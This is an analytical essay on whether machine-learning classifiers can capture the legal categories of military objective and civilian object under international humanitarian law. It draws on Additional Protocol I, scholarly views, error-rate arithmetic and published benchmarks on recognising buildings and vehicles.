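# Can classifiers encode legal categories such as military objective and civilian object?

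## What does the law ask, and what does a classifier do?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its central rule on attacks, distinction, allows armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as patches of a satellite image, into categories its builders chose beforehand. Armed forces now use classifiers to find vehicles, buildings and people in sensor data and to propose some of them as targets. This raises the question of whether a classifier's categories can be the legal ones.

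The label "tank" describes a physical thing, whereas "military objective" describes how a thing relates to the enemy's operations and the attacker's plans at a particular moment.

### The rules on attack

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, so the same rules cover both. Article 48, the basic rule, requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.

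Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, wholly or in part, must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law stresses that the object must meet both parts in the particular case, rather than in general terms. *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (Richard, 2019) collects examples from American military guidance. Military equipment qualifies by its nature and a mountain pass by its location. A school qualifies by use once enemy troops take up position in it, and a civilian runway may qualify by purpose if the enemy is likely to need it after losing its own.

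The Protocol defines a civilian object as any object that is not a military objective. A bakery, a bicycle and a school that enemy soldiers left last week are all civilian objects, but they share no feature that a camera could detect. Engineers building a classifier can collect pictures of bakeries and bicycles, but they cannot collect a representative sample of everything that is not a military objective. Nor can anyone establish that something is a civilian object without first asking whether it is a military objective. The Protocol also defines civilians by exclusion, as persons outside the armed forces, and adds a presumption of civilian status for cases of doubt.

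An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the attacker may expect the incidental harm (civilians killed or hurt, or civilian objects damaged) to be excessive when set against the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. The Protocol gives no figure for "excessive". The rule compares the harm and advantage expected before the strike, so the death toll alone does not settle whether the attacker broke it.

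Article 57(2)(a) turns these prohibitions into duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is a military one and that no special protection covers it. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid incidental harm, or at least minimise it, and refrain from launching an attack that would breach proportionality. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, so a judgement that was correct at the planning stage may still have to be revised.

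### Which states the rules bind

A treaty binds only the states that join it. According to Henckaerts (2005), 162 states had ratified Additional Protocol I when the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, published its study of customary IHL. The United States had signed the Protocol in 1977 but not ratified it. President Reagan declined to seek ratification in 1987, calling the Protocol "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed".

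Much of the content binds the United States anyway, as customary international law. Custom arises from what states generally do out of a sense of legal obligation, and it applies to all states, whether or not they have signed a treaty. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024) notes one limited exception, for a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. The ICRC study found 161 customary rules, and Maritano (2025), in *Twenty years on*, counts 135 of them as applying both in wars between states and in conflicts that involve armed groups. Henckaerts's list includes the duty to distinguish objects, the two-part definition of a military objective, the negative definition of a civilian object, the proportionality rule and the main precautions, all of which apply in both kinds of conflict. The International Court of Justice called distinction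 an "intransgressible" principle of customary law in 1996, as Dinstein notes in *Legitimate Military Objectives*.

American officials have never accepted the ICRC study as a whole, but their own statements of the core rules are much the same. *Military objectives*, a reference page from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, quotes the State Department's Legal Adviser, who in 2016 listed the Article 52(2) definition among the customary rules for conflicts with armed groups. Richard reports that Pentagon lawyers also regarded the ban on attacking civilian objects as customary, except for its clause on reprisals. The United States also accepts proportionality in attack, and in 2023 the Pentagon dropped its objection to a presumption of civilian status in doubtful cases.

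States can agree on the definition of a military objective but disagree about what it covers. In its manual, the Pentagon interprets "military action" broadly enough to include an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, a term that does not appear in the treaty. Two states could therefore label the same factory differently, and a classifier trained on one state's labels would reflect that state's interpretation of the law.

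### How a classifier works

Suppose that engineers want a program to find military cargo trucks in drone images. They start with thousands of pictures of vehicles that people have labelled "military truck" or "other". The program receives each picture as a grid of numbers, with one or more for the brightness of each pixel. It uses these numbers to compute features, which are measurable properties such as edges, proportions, textures and heat patterns. Engineers used to design features by hand, but the usual method today is a neural network, in which training shapes the features.

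The program then combines the features into a score, often between 0 and 1. Early in training, the scores are close to random. An algorithm compares each score with the human label and slightly adjusts the program's weights to reduce the mismatch. The weights are the numbers that set how much each feature counts. The algorithm repeats this process over the whole collection many times. Finally, engineers test the program on labelled pictures held back from training.

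This procedure doesn't give the program the meaning of a label. Training strengthens whatever features happen to separate the pictures with one label from those with the other. If most of the military trucks in the collection stood on mud and most of the other vehicles stood on asphalt, mud will raise the score. If the labellers recorded only the type of vehicle, the score indicates the type of vehicle, whatever the score is called on the screen.

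Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the program reports a match. Any threshold allows two kinds of error. A false positive is a match reported for something outside the class. A false negative, or miss, is a member of the class that the program fails to report. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

The counts below are invented to show how the usual error measures work. The drone has filmed 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are military trucks.

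| | Military trucks | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program reports a match | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Program reports no match | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real targets that the program finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly marks as targets, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The false discovery rate is the share of things marked as targets that are not targets. Of the 288 vehicles on the list, 198 are not military trucks, so the false discovery rate is about 69%, even though recall is high and the false positive rate is low.

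The gap comes from the rarity of the targets. If π is the share of targets among everything the program examines, then

false discovery rate = FPR × (1 − π) / [FPR × (1 − π) + recall × π],

where FPR is the false positive rate. With π at 1%, as in the table, the result is 69%. If the same program, with the same recall and the same false positive rate, worked on a military convoy route where half the vehicles were army trucks, the false discovery rate would fall to about 2%. A developer who advertises 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate may be entirely accurate and still have left out the number that an officer with a target list most needs. That number also depends on the place and the day, so no laboratory test can fix it in advance.

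A stricter threshold would lower the false discovery rate, but the program would miss more trucks. Suppose it cut the false positives from 198 to 20 and the correct matches from 90 to 60. The false discovery rate would drop to 25%, but the program would miss 40 of the 100 trucks instead of 10.

Which error endangers civilians depends on what the program looks for. If it looks for targets, the main danger is a false positive, in which it mistakes a civilian object for a target. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that armed forces could also build tools to track civilian populations or recognise protective emblems. If a program looks for the red cross on a roof, the dangerous error is failing to detect one that is there.

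### Detecting, recognising and judging a truck

People often say that a system "identifies targets", and the phrase runs together three tasks. Take one truck on a road at night.

Detecting means finding that something is there. For example, a thermal camera registers a warm, moving shape against a cooler road, and the software draws a box around it. Recognising means assigning the shape to a physical type, such as a six-wheeled cargo truck, perhaps of a model that the enemy's army uses. Engineers can check both results by inspecting the vehicle.

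Judging means deciding whether the truck is a military objective, and inspecting it up close may not be enough. A truck hauling shells to an artillery battery contributes to military action, while the same model is a civilian object if a farmer bought it as army surplus and is carrying grain to market. A baker's van with mortar rounds under the flour sacks may be a military objective, although it doesn't look like an army vehicle. An army truck assigned exclusively to carrying the wounded has special protection as a medical transport. In the table above, a match on that ambulance could count as a success because it is a military truck, but the law would forbid attacking it. The error measures compare the program's output with the labels, and only someone who knows the law and the situation can say whether the labels match legal status.

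The law requires more than a sound judgement about the truck. If the truck has stopped beside a crowded clinic, the attacker must also weigh the expected harm to the people inside.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats the gap as less of a problem. It argues that in wars between regular armies, where the aim is to destroy equipment, distinction is mostly a matter of recognising objects such as tanks, fighter jets and ammunition depots. The argument is persuasive for tanks. Hardly anyone but armies uses them, so lawyers can settle the status of the whole type beforehand and the machine only has to recognise them. The article concedes that an anti-tank weapon might strike civilian construction vehicles that fit its target profile, but argues that this possibility does not make the weapon unlawful in itself, and that the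 legal question is whether a commander should have used it in that area. That is a fair reading of the Protocol, but it means that the classifier does not make the legal judgement.

The argument fits trucks less well than tanks, because armies and haulage firms can drive the same models. American guidance lists transports among the things that are military by nature, but the wording Richard reproduces is "equipment used as military transports", and a truck's outline does not reveal its use.

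Legal qualification means deciding that an attacker may lawfully strike an object, a person or a whole class of them. Classification means deciding that a given object or person belongs to a class that someone has already qualified. Recognising a tank can be classification. Deciding that the baker's van has become a military objective is legal qualification, and it requires facts about the van's load and journey.

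### Software that proposes and weapons that select

Two kinds of system use classifiers in targeting. A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action to a person, who decides. According to the ICRC, these systems combine sources such as satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals, and present analyses, recommendations and predictions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that this definition includes missiles that home in on radar emissions and the close-in guns that navies have used for decades against incoming missiles.

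The legal debate focused on autonomous weapons for about ten years and has only more recently spread to other military uses of AI, according to the ICRC's *Expert Consultation report*. Militaries already use AI decision support in war. A report from the University of Southern Denmark examines its use in Project Maven, the American programme that applies machine learning to surveillance imagery, and in the Russia–Ukraine and Israel–Hamas wars.

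Whether a classifier can encode legal categories matters even when software only proposes targets and a person makes the final decision. The ICRC's position is that a human must determine whether an object is a military objective, and that software may inform that determination but not replace it. On this view, using even a classifier that never made a mistake would not fulfil the duty in Article 57. But the ICRC also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, which grows stronger under stress. An officer who approves a list of "military objectives" without checking the basis for the labels has substituted the classifier's category for the legal one, and the approval changes little about how the targets were chosen.

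The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which object it will strike, or exactly when, so they have to make the legal judgement in advance and in general terms, by choosing the target profile, area and duration. The ICRC therefore wants new treaty rules limiting these weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, the category in which an object's type comes closest to determining its legal status.

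## Which parts of the legal definition can a sensor detect?

A list of permitted targets would suit a classifier better than a general definition, because engineers could collect pictures of every item on it. Sassòli and Cameron (2006), in *The Protection of Civilian Objects*, describe one such list, written by a commission of jurists at The Hague in 1923, which limited aerial bombing to military forces, depots, arms factories and a few other things. The ICRC proposed another in 1956. Neither became a treaty, and both contained conditions that no one could check from a picture. The 1923 text covered transport lines only if they served military purposes, and the 1956 list covered only railways and bridges of "fundamental military importance".

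Article 52(2) defines military objectives in general terms. Dinstein regrets this because he thinks abstract wording gives a commander no workable test for verifying a target, and he would have added a list of examples. Sassòli and Cameron prefer the flexible wording. In their view, an object becomes a military objective because of how the enemy uses it or what the attacker could gain from it, rather than because of its intrinsic character. If they are right, a sensor pointed at the object can supply only part of the evidence, and how much it can supply depends on which clause of the definition is being applied.

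### Nature and location

Nature means the object's intrinsic character. Dinstein's list of things that are military by nature includes tanks, artillery, warships, missile sites and fortifications. Many of these have shapes, heat patterns or radar emissions that few civilian objects share, so a good image or signal may be nearly enough to identify an object as military by nature.

The same list also includes weapons laboratories, factories that make military supplies, intelligence-gathering centres and power plants that serve the armed forces, so not every military objective "by nature" can be recognised on sight. A weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory. Dinstein asks who could say whether a textile factory is making uniforms or civilian clothing. To find out, one would need evidence from order books, deliveries or someone who works there. Dinstein also counts a deserted barracks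 as a military objective, but a classifier that looked for soldiers and vehicles would find none there.

A satellite can fix an object's position to within metres, but the location clause depends on what that position means for the fighting. A mountain pass or a hill that controls a harbour entrance may qualify, and so may a supermarket inside a military base. Maps and elevation data show where the pass runs and which roads meet there, but not whether either army currently needs it.

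Schmitt (2024), in *Naval War College situation*, reports a harder case from a workshop of military lawyers and academics. In the workshop's fictional war, troops have to advance past eight buildings. Reliable intelligence indicates that the enemy has prepared ambushes in three of them, but not which three. The workshop treated all eight, as a group, as a military objective by location. Five of the buildings contain no enemy position and may look like any others in the city. Their status comes from the enemy's plan and the route the attacking troops have to take.

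### Use and purpose

Use means what the object is doing now, and a sensor can sometimes capture the decisive fact directly. In September 1914 the French army requisitioned Paris taxis to carry reserves to the front. Anyone who saw soldiers climb into them would have had the evidence needed of military use, even though the cars looked the same as the day before. Likewise, a camera may record a sniper firing from a church steeple.

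However, much military use happens indoors. Schmitt's workshop considered an armed group that stored its drones in a school gymnasium, several home garages and a hospital's ambulance bay. The lawyers concluded that the storage made those structures military objectives, though the hospital was also entitled to a warning before any attack. They could reach that conclusion because the scenario included intelligence about what was inside, whereas an aerial camera would have recorded only the roofs.

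Sometimes a sensor can record all the relevant evidence without settling the legal question. The same workshop discussed a television station that broadcast for the armed group. The station contributed effectively to military action if its broadcasts urged civilians to interfere directly with military operations, but not if they only inspired patriotic support. A receiver could record every word and software could transcribe it, but someone would still have to decide whether a speech urged interference or only inspired support.

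If there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, is contributing to military action, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not. Lawyers disagree about how far that caution extends. Dinstein argues that because no visible marks distinguish a passenger train from a troop train, pilots may treat an inter-city train as a military objective unless something shows that the passengers are civilians. That is hard to reconcile with the presumption if passenger trains count as normally civilian. What a classifier should report when the image is uninformative depends on how this disagreement is resolved.

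Purpose, the last of the four, means intended future use, so the military use has not yet begun. The evidence would be a mobilisation plan, an intercepted order or a prisoner's account. Dinstein gives the example of a luxury liner that a state openly plans to convert into a troop ship when war breaks out. The ship's status depends on that plan, which a photograph of the ship would not show.

The bombing of the abbey of Monte Cassino in 1944 shows the danger of inferring an enemy's intention from a building's physical suitability. The abbey stood on such a good observation point that the Allies assumed no army could have resisted using it, but the Germans had refrained. A classifier trained on buildings that armies had occupied could easily make the same mistake, because a commanding view would be one of its best predictors. Dinstein argues that purpose must rest on the enemy's known intentions,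 not on a worst-case guess. Schmitt likewise requires information about the enemy's intent rather than speculation about what its forces may do.

Even when the enemy's intentions are known, legal scholars may disagree about how to label an object. Suppose an intercepted order reveals a plan to store shells in a school next week. Dinstein holds that the school may not be attacked until the shells have arrived. Schmitt counts a civilian structure as a military objective if the attacker reasonably expects the enemy to store weapons there, so the school could already qualify.

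### An advantage for whom?

The first condition is that an object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. The contribution need not be tied to a particular battle. Schmitt describes the required contribution as "actual and discernible". This condition concerns the enemy, so an attacker can gather evidence for it by watching the enemy, for example by following shells from a depot to a gun battery.

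The other condition is that destroying, capturing or neutralising the object must offer the attacker a definite military advantage, which Dinstein explains as a concrete and perceptible one. Because the advantage must be military, pushing the enemy towards concessions in negotiations does not count. Sassòli and Cameron add that an attack mainly meant to break civilian morale would be unlawful even if its target were military in nature.

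Destroying a bridge that carries enemy supplies offers an obvious advantage if the attacker intends to hold the near bank, but it may offer none if the attacker's own tanks need to cross tomorrow. In that case, capturing the bridge would offer the advantage. A drone would film the same bridge either way. Article 52(2) mentions capture as well as destruction, so the bridge might be a military objective in both cases, but a pilot could not tell from that label alone whether bombing it served any military end.

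Dinstein reports the dominant view that the military advantage may come from "an attack as a whole" rather than from each part of it. An attacker may therefore justify an air raid that achieves nothing perceptible by itself because it draws the enemy's attention to the wrong sector of the front. The reason for attacking that particular target then lies in a deception plan at the attacker's headquarters. The attack as a whole must still be a finite operation, so the attacker cannot cite the eventual benefit to the entire war.

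The phrase "in the circumstances ruling at the time" requires both conditions to be met in the present. Sassòli and Cameron call it crucial because enemy troops could some day occupy almost any building, and without the phrase that possibility would make every building a target. A correct label can therefore become wrong when the front moves or the attacker changes plans.

The treaty requires both that an object contribute to the enemy's military action and that attacking it offer a military advantage. For most targets in an active battle, the first condition probably implies the second, so watching the enemy would be enough. Dinstein quotes a broader claim from an earlier book that Sassòli co-wrote, which says one cannot imagine an object that helps one side's military action and whose destruction would not benefit the other. But Sassòli and Cameron later applied the two conditions separately,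 writing that it is unlawful to attack a tank if destroying it offers no military advantage in the given situation. They doubt that the tank then becomes a "civilian object", as the wording of the Protocol suggests, but they do not doubt that attacking it is prohibited. Dinstein, by contrast, writes that objects military by nature are automatically legitimate targets, and a program that marks every tank as a military objective is consistent only with his view.

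A sensor cannot see an army's plans in the scene it records. The army could give those plans to the software, but a program that used them would be doing more than image classification. People outside the army face a bigger obstacle because, as the ICRC's casebook notes, assessing the legality of an attack requires knowledge of both parties' military plans, which the parties do not publish and have no duty to publish. A researcher building a training set from past strikes could label the structures "school" or "bridge", but usually could not establish which of them had been military objectives when they were attacked.

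### A tank, a bridge and a school

The table works through the clauses for three objects and notes what evidence each would need.

| Clause | Tank | Bridge | School building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Military equipment. Shape and heat usually show it. | Dinstein includes bridges on major routes. An image shows the bridge, and a map shows the route. | Civilian. Layout or markings may show that it is a school. |
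| Location | Seldom needed, since nature is enough. | Often decisive, for example if it is the enemy's only crossing. Needs a map and knowledge of where the armies are heading. | Possible in unusual cases, such as a building on an ambush route. Needs intelligence and the attacker's route. |
| Purpose | Seldom needed. | The enemy plans to cross later. Needs evidence of the plan. | The enemy plans to store weapons there. Needs evidence of the plan, and lawyers disagree about whether that suffices. |
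| Use | Seldom needed. | Troops or supplies are crossing. A camera can see this while it happens. | Fighters or weapons are inside. The roof may hide them. |
| Effective contribution | Normally follows from its nature. | Depends on its role in enemy movements. | Depends on what is happening inside, and for whom. |
| Definite military advantage | Likely in battle, but depends on what the attacker gains. | Depends on whether the attacker wants to block, seize or cross it. | Depends on what the enemy would lose if the attacker destroyed it now. |

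Images provide most of the evidence needed to classify a tank, but much less of the evidence needed to classify a bridge or a school. Bridges also qualify as military objectives more often than schools do. Dinstein rejects some writers' view that a bridge's status, like a school's, depends entirely on the situation. He argues that a bridge normally has some actual or potential military use, whereas a school becomes a military objective only in extraordinary circumstances. During the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, the destruction of bridges over the Euphrates hampered the movement of Iraqi forces and supplies.

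A classifier can learn which types of object are usually military objectives. If most bridges in a war zone qualify, a program that labels every bridge a military objective will be right most of the time. Some of its mistakes will be footbridges that no army could use or wants to use, and the operator can't identify them from the bridge's shape or the program's average accuracy.

### One refinery, two legal labels

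The parties could share all the evidence about some objects, including the attacker's plans, and still disagree about the label. The main dispute is over objects that sustain a war by earning money for it. The United States interprets "military action" to include the enemy's war-sustaining capability. An American naval handbook gives the example of Union forces destroying raw cotton in the Civil War because its sale paid for almost all of the Confederacy's arms and ammunition.

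Dinstein considers the link between cotton and combat too remote. The argument for attacking cotton would also justify attacking the coffee or banana crop of a country that depends on exporting it, and almost any civilian activity could be said to sustain a long war. Dinstein would require a close connection to military action, and notes that the San Remo Manual, a 1995 restatement of the law of naval warfare, rejected similar wording. The ICRC also excludes objects whose contribution to the enemy is purely economic or financial.

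The United States has acted on its interpretation. To cut off ISIS's oil income, it and its coalition partners attacked wells, refineries and tanker trucks that the group controlled. Schmitt's workshop constructed a similar hypothetical, in which an armed group seizes refineries, sells the oil on the black market and puts all the money into a central treasury. About 70% of the proceeds then pay for military operations and 30% for civilian purposes. The refineries are military objectives on the American view but not on the ICRC's, because the ICRC considers the link between the oil and the fighting too indirect.

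In Schmitt's analysis, the refineries would also qualify if the group sent the proceeds directly to its fighting units or set them aside for military activities. Allocating the proceeds differently could therefore change the refineries' legal status without changing the pipes, the storage tanks or the heat from the flare stack.

Dinstein rejects the war-sustaining argument but accepts that oil installations can be military objectives, as part of the infrastructure of military industry. The ICRC's casebook likewise mentions general agreement that extraction industries supplying weapons factories qualify. One lawyer might therefore label a refinery "military objective" because it fuels the army, and another because its revenue sustains the war effort. If the refinery stopped supplying the army and sold everything abroad, only the second lawyer's reason would still support the label. A training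 set that recorded the label without the reason would lack the information needed to revise it.

More data wouldn't settle the dispute over the refinery, because an American lawyer and an ICRC lawyer can interpret the same words differently. When people label images differently because they are tired or the picture is blurred, engineers can average several opinions. Averaging the lawyers' answers would give the refinery a score of 0.5, which neither of them would accept. Each side can offer a legal argument for its label, and whoever builds the classifier has to choose between them before training starts.

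### The stages of targeting

Choosing between those interpretations is part of legal qualification, which Wolf (2025) separates from classification in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. Wolf adds a third stage, identification, which establishes that the person or building at a given place is the one already on the list. Between qualification and classification, someone has to choose the sorting method and the features it will use.

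Targeting mistakes can occur at the qualification stage or the identification stage. A legal adviser who wrongly decides that an armed group's civilian tax collectors are lawful targets makes an error of qualification, and even a perfect classifier would apply that decision. The attackers made an error of identification in 1999 when NATO aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which they had mistaken for a different building. Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets must cover every stage, because careless identification could undo even the most thorough legal analysis.

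Soldiers who meet a possible target face to face usually need either to classify the person as a member of an armed group or to identify a particular commander they were sent to find, but not both. Targeting with software that searches a database may require both, and each step adds a chance of error. The software first uses records to classify a person as a member of the group, and the army must later find that person in a street or a house.

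Wolf finds few concrete signs that states intend to use AI for legal qualification, though they use it for classification and identification. Wolf illustrates this with a press account of Lavender, without vouching for the account's accuracy. The Israeli army reportedly used the system in Gaza to rate residents by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. If the account is right, people had probably already decided that operatives of the two groups were lawful targets, and the software looked for people who resembled known operatives.

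### What the features stand for

Wolf also distinguishes two kinds of feature that a classifier can use. A legally determinative feature is the fact that makes something a lawful target, and a proxy feature is a detectable sign that correlates with that fact. Suppose lawyers have determined that certain people are lawful targets because they carry munitions for an armed group. A system that detects someone doing this uses the legally determinative feature, while a system that looks for people driving between two villages at night uses a proxy.

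A sensor often cannot detect the part of the determinative feature that connects an object to one side of the war. A camera might recognise mortar rounds on the back of a truck, but the relevant fact is whether the driver is carrying them for the armed group. The driver might instead be taking captured ammunition to a disposal site.

The uniform is Wolf's example of a strong proxy. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and a uniform is evidence that they do. This evidence is very good in a war between states that are able and willing to make all their combatants, and nobody else, wear uniforms. The chance that a person in uniform is not a member may then be small enough to ignore, though it is never zero. In many current conflicts no single sign is as reliable, because fighters dress like civilians and try to avoid showing any reliable proxy. Systems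 then combine many weak signs, which raises the question, discussed later, of how much certainty the law requires.

A system that relies on a proxy can misread the proxy, or the proxy can fail to match the legal fact. In a hypothetical example, a classifier identifies 100 people as wearing enemy uniform, and 95 of them are. If 98% of the people who wear that uniform belong to the enemy's forces, about 93 of the 100 are members. In a second conflict, civilians and fighters both wear surplus army jackets that look like the uniform, and only half of the wearers are fighters. If the same classifier is again right about the clothing of 95 people out of 100, only about 48 of the 100 are fighters. (Both figures leave out any fighters among the five mistaken detections.) A test on labelled photographs of clothing would give the same result for both conflicts, because it measures only how often the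 classifier misreads the clothing.

Members of the armed forces are not always lawful targets, even when they wear the uniform that the classifier was built to detect. Medical personnel and chaplains attached to the armed forces are protected from attack, as are soldiers who have surrendered or are out of action because of wounds or sickness.

Among objects, a tank's silhouette is a strong proxy for military equipment, much like a uniform in a war between disciplined armies. For a school, the deciding fact might be munitions in the basement, while the visible proxies might be army trucks at the gate or armed men at the door. Those signs would also fit a school where soldiers were delivering food to displaced families. An engineer could make a classifier almost perfect at recognising army trucks without making it any better at telling a school used as a munitions depot from one used as a shelter.

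### Observation, recognition and judgement

In 2020 the legal scholar Elliot Winter divided the task of distinction into three abilities a machine would need: observation, recognition and judgement. Winter concluded that autonomous weapons fail at this task.

Any general finding about all autonomous weapons has to rest on the judgement step. Failures of observation depend on the sensor, the weather and the distance, and better equipment can reduce them. Failures of recognition depend on the object and the training data, so a system that confuses two kinds of truck may still recognise a warship reliably. But even perfect recognition of a school and the army trucks outside it would not settle whether either condition of Article 52(2) was met.

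The argument is persuasive for a weapon sent into a city with instructions to find military objectives, but it assumes that the weapon must make the legal judgement itself. If people have already judged a whole class of objects to be military objectives, as they can with tanks, the weapon mostly has to observe and recognise them. A later section examines whether commanders can make that judgement reliably in advance.

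Article 52(2) also does not require the evidence to come from a camera. Software that received intelligence reports, intercepted orders and the attacker's own plans would have much more of the relevant information than an image classifier. It would then need to weigh conflicting reports about the enemy's intentions and apply one state's interpretation of "military action". Testing how well it recognised vehicles would provide almost no evidence of how well it did either task.

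## How well do current systems recognise what they are shown?

Outsiders can seldom establish which buildings or vehicles were military objectives on a given day, so researchers test classifiers on labels that are easier to obtain, such as "hospital", "tank" or "person". A high score shows that the classifier recognises hospitals, tanks or people. How much it shows about recognising lawful targets depends on where the labels came from and how closely they match legal status.

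### Buildings seen from above

*Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset of more than a million satellite images from 207 countries and territories, with buildings and land sorted into 63 categories, including "military facility", "hospital" and "educational institution". A place was labelled a "military facility", for example, if a map compiled by volunteers listed it as one and an online crowd then agreed that the satellite image showed it. The test was easier than a real search because each image came with a box already drawn around the place, so the program only had to classify it.

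Christie and colleagues reported their results as F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of reported matches that are correct (one minus the false discovery rate). With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

A perfect program scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is poor. The invented truck finder described earlier, with 90% recall but only 31% precision, would score 0.46. The table gives scores for eight of the categories. One version of the network received only metadata, such as the approximate location, the time, the camera angle and the size of the box, another received only images, and a third received both.

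| Category | Metadata only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage tank | 0.140 | 0.921 | 0.924 |
| Oil or gas facility | 0.522 | 0.773 | 0.865 |
| Road bridge | 0.000 | 0.738 | 0.756 |
| Place of worship | 0.362 | 0.658 | 0.735 |
| Military facility | 0.426 | 0.564 | 0.655 |
| Educational institution | 0.157 | 0.475 | 0.557 |
| Hospital | 0.012 | 0.404 | 0.458 |
| Police station | 0.068 | 0.237 | 0.329 |

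Storage tanks have a distinctive shape, but a building is a hospital or a police station mostly because of what people do inside it, and from above it may look like any other large block. Christie and colleagues warned that a single overhead image may not be enough to identify a building's purpose. Hospitals have special protection in war, so a program meant to keep them off target lists would need high recall on a category where this network did badly.

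The score for military facilities looks better, but a network that received only metadata and no image still scored 0.43. It presumably relied on regularities in the collection, such as the locations of the military sites or the sizes of the boxes around them. Christie and colleagues included this metadata-only network partly to measure such bias. They also found that metadata was useful beyond the bias, since adding it to the images slightly raised the average F1 score, from 0.693 to 0.702, on the test cases that the metadata-only network got wrong.

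Even a perfect score on "military facility" would leave most of the legal test unanswered. The label includes peacetime bases and doesn't record whether the armies that own them are at war. The box around a base may also contain its hospital, which is generally protected from attack.

Classifying a place from several images also differs from the legal test. Combining the views of a place raised the average F1 score of an image-only network from 0.618 to 0.678. The first and last views were on average 3.8 years apart, and the network gave the whole sequence one label. That is sensible for a map, but Article 52(2) concerns the circumstances at the time of the attack. A school that soldiers occupied last week would still look like a school in most of the sequence.

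These scores are nine years old, and a current network would probably do better. But it is still difficult to infer a building's purpose from its roof, so several later projects have added other kinds of data.

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Every Building's Function in Large-Scale Urban Areas*, mapped the functions of about 1.6 million buildings in Shanghai using optical images, estimates of building height and measurements of light at night. Homes were generally taller and dimmer than commercial buildings, which gave off the most light. The researchers took their labels from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, and merged its more than 100 building functions into seven, none of them military. The finished map had an overall accuracy of 81.81% when checked against more than 20,000 points.

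Accuracy was lower for public services and public health, but these are the two rarest classes, so they barely affect the overall figure. Public-health buildings make up 1.76% of the map and public-service buildings 0.43%. If the test points followed the same proportions, a map that mislabelled all of these buildings and nothing else would be almost 98% accurate.

Common classes also make it easy to be right by luck. Half the map is residential and over a third industrial, so random guessing in those proportions would be correct about 38% of the time. A measure called kappa corrects for this:

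kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The figure for Shanghai is about 71%. War could lower both figures, because a blackout or a damaged power grid would remove the differences in night-time light.

*GBA-UBF* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2025) assigns a function to nearly four million buildings in six cities of southern China's Greater Bay Area, using place listings from Baidu Maps, a commercial service, instead of images. The method first gives each building a candidate label based on the listings in and around it, with nearer listings counting for more. It then adjusts the labels to fit those of neighbouring buildings, and finally corrects them around landmark facilities. The resulting labels scored 0.58 on an index that the researchers designed. The index compares the labels with a heat map made from the same kind of listings, so it mainly measures whether the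 dataset agrees with its own source. The researchers also did some checks in the field.

The five classes are residential, commercial, public services, technology and industry, and educational and cultural. "Public services" includes both healthcare and government agencies, so a hospital and a defence ministry could have the same label. Chen and colleagues left out a mixed-use class because it would have made labelling much harder and scholars don't agree on a definition, so each building is labelled only by its dominant function.

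The neighbour adjustment is reasonable for city planning, where shops cluster together, but it would be dangerous in targeting, where a building's neighbours may have a different status. The Iranian school in Minab that a missile hit in 2026, for example, stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

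*CMAB* (Zhang, Zhao and Long, 2024), the largest of these projects, covers 29 million buildings in 3,667 Chinese urban areas. A neural network traced the roofs in satellite images. A separate model then predicted each building's function from its height, shape and surroundings, with Baidu's map categories as the correct answers. The researchers report accuracy mostly above 80% for the building attributes they checked, which include function, height, age and quality.

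Chen and colleagues argue that accuracy soon levels off with imagery alone, and that map listings supply the missing information about what people do in a building. Listings work for shops and clinics because their operators want customers and patients to find them. An armed group that keeps rockets in a garage has no reason to list it, so the listings that improved these civilian maps would not help a targeting officer find the garage.

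### Vehicles and people

Vehicles ought to be easier, because a tank's shape is good evidence of what it is. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors that anyone can download are good enough for armed forces. They ran eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames showed people, civilian cars and vans, and military vehicles such as T-72 tanks and self-propelled howitzers. Only the project's partners have the footage, so no public model could have been trained on it.

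The test used two labels, "person" and "vehicle". Liezenga and colleagues merged civilian and military vehicles so that they could evaluate models trained on civilian pictures. A perfect score would therefore not show that a detector could tell a T-72 from a delivery van. They acknowledge this limitation and write that a human operator would have to assess the threat from anything the model detected.

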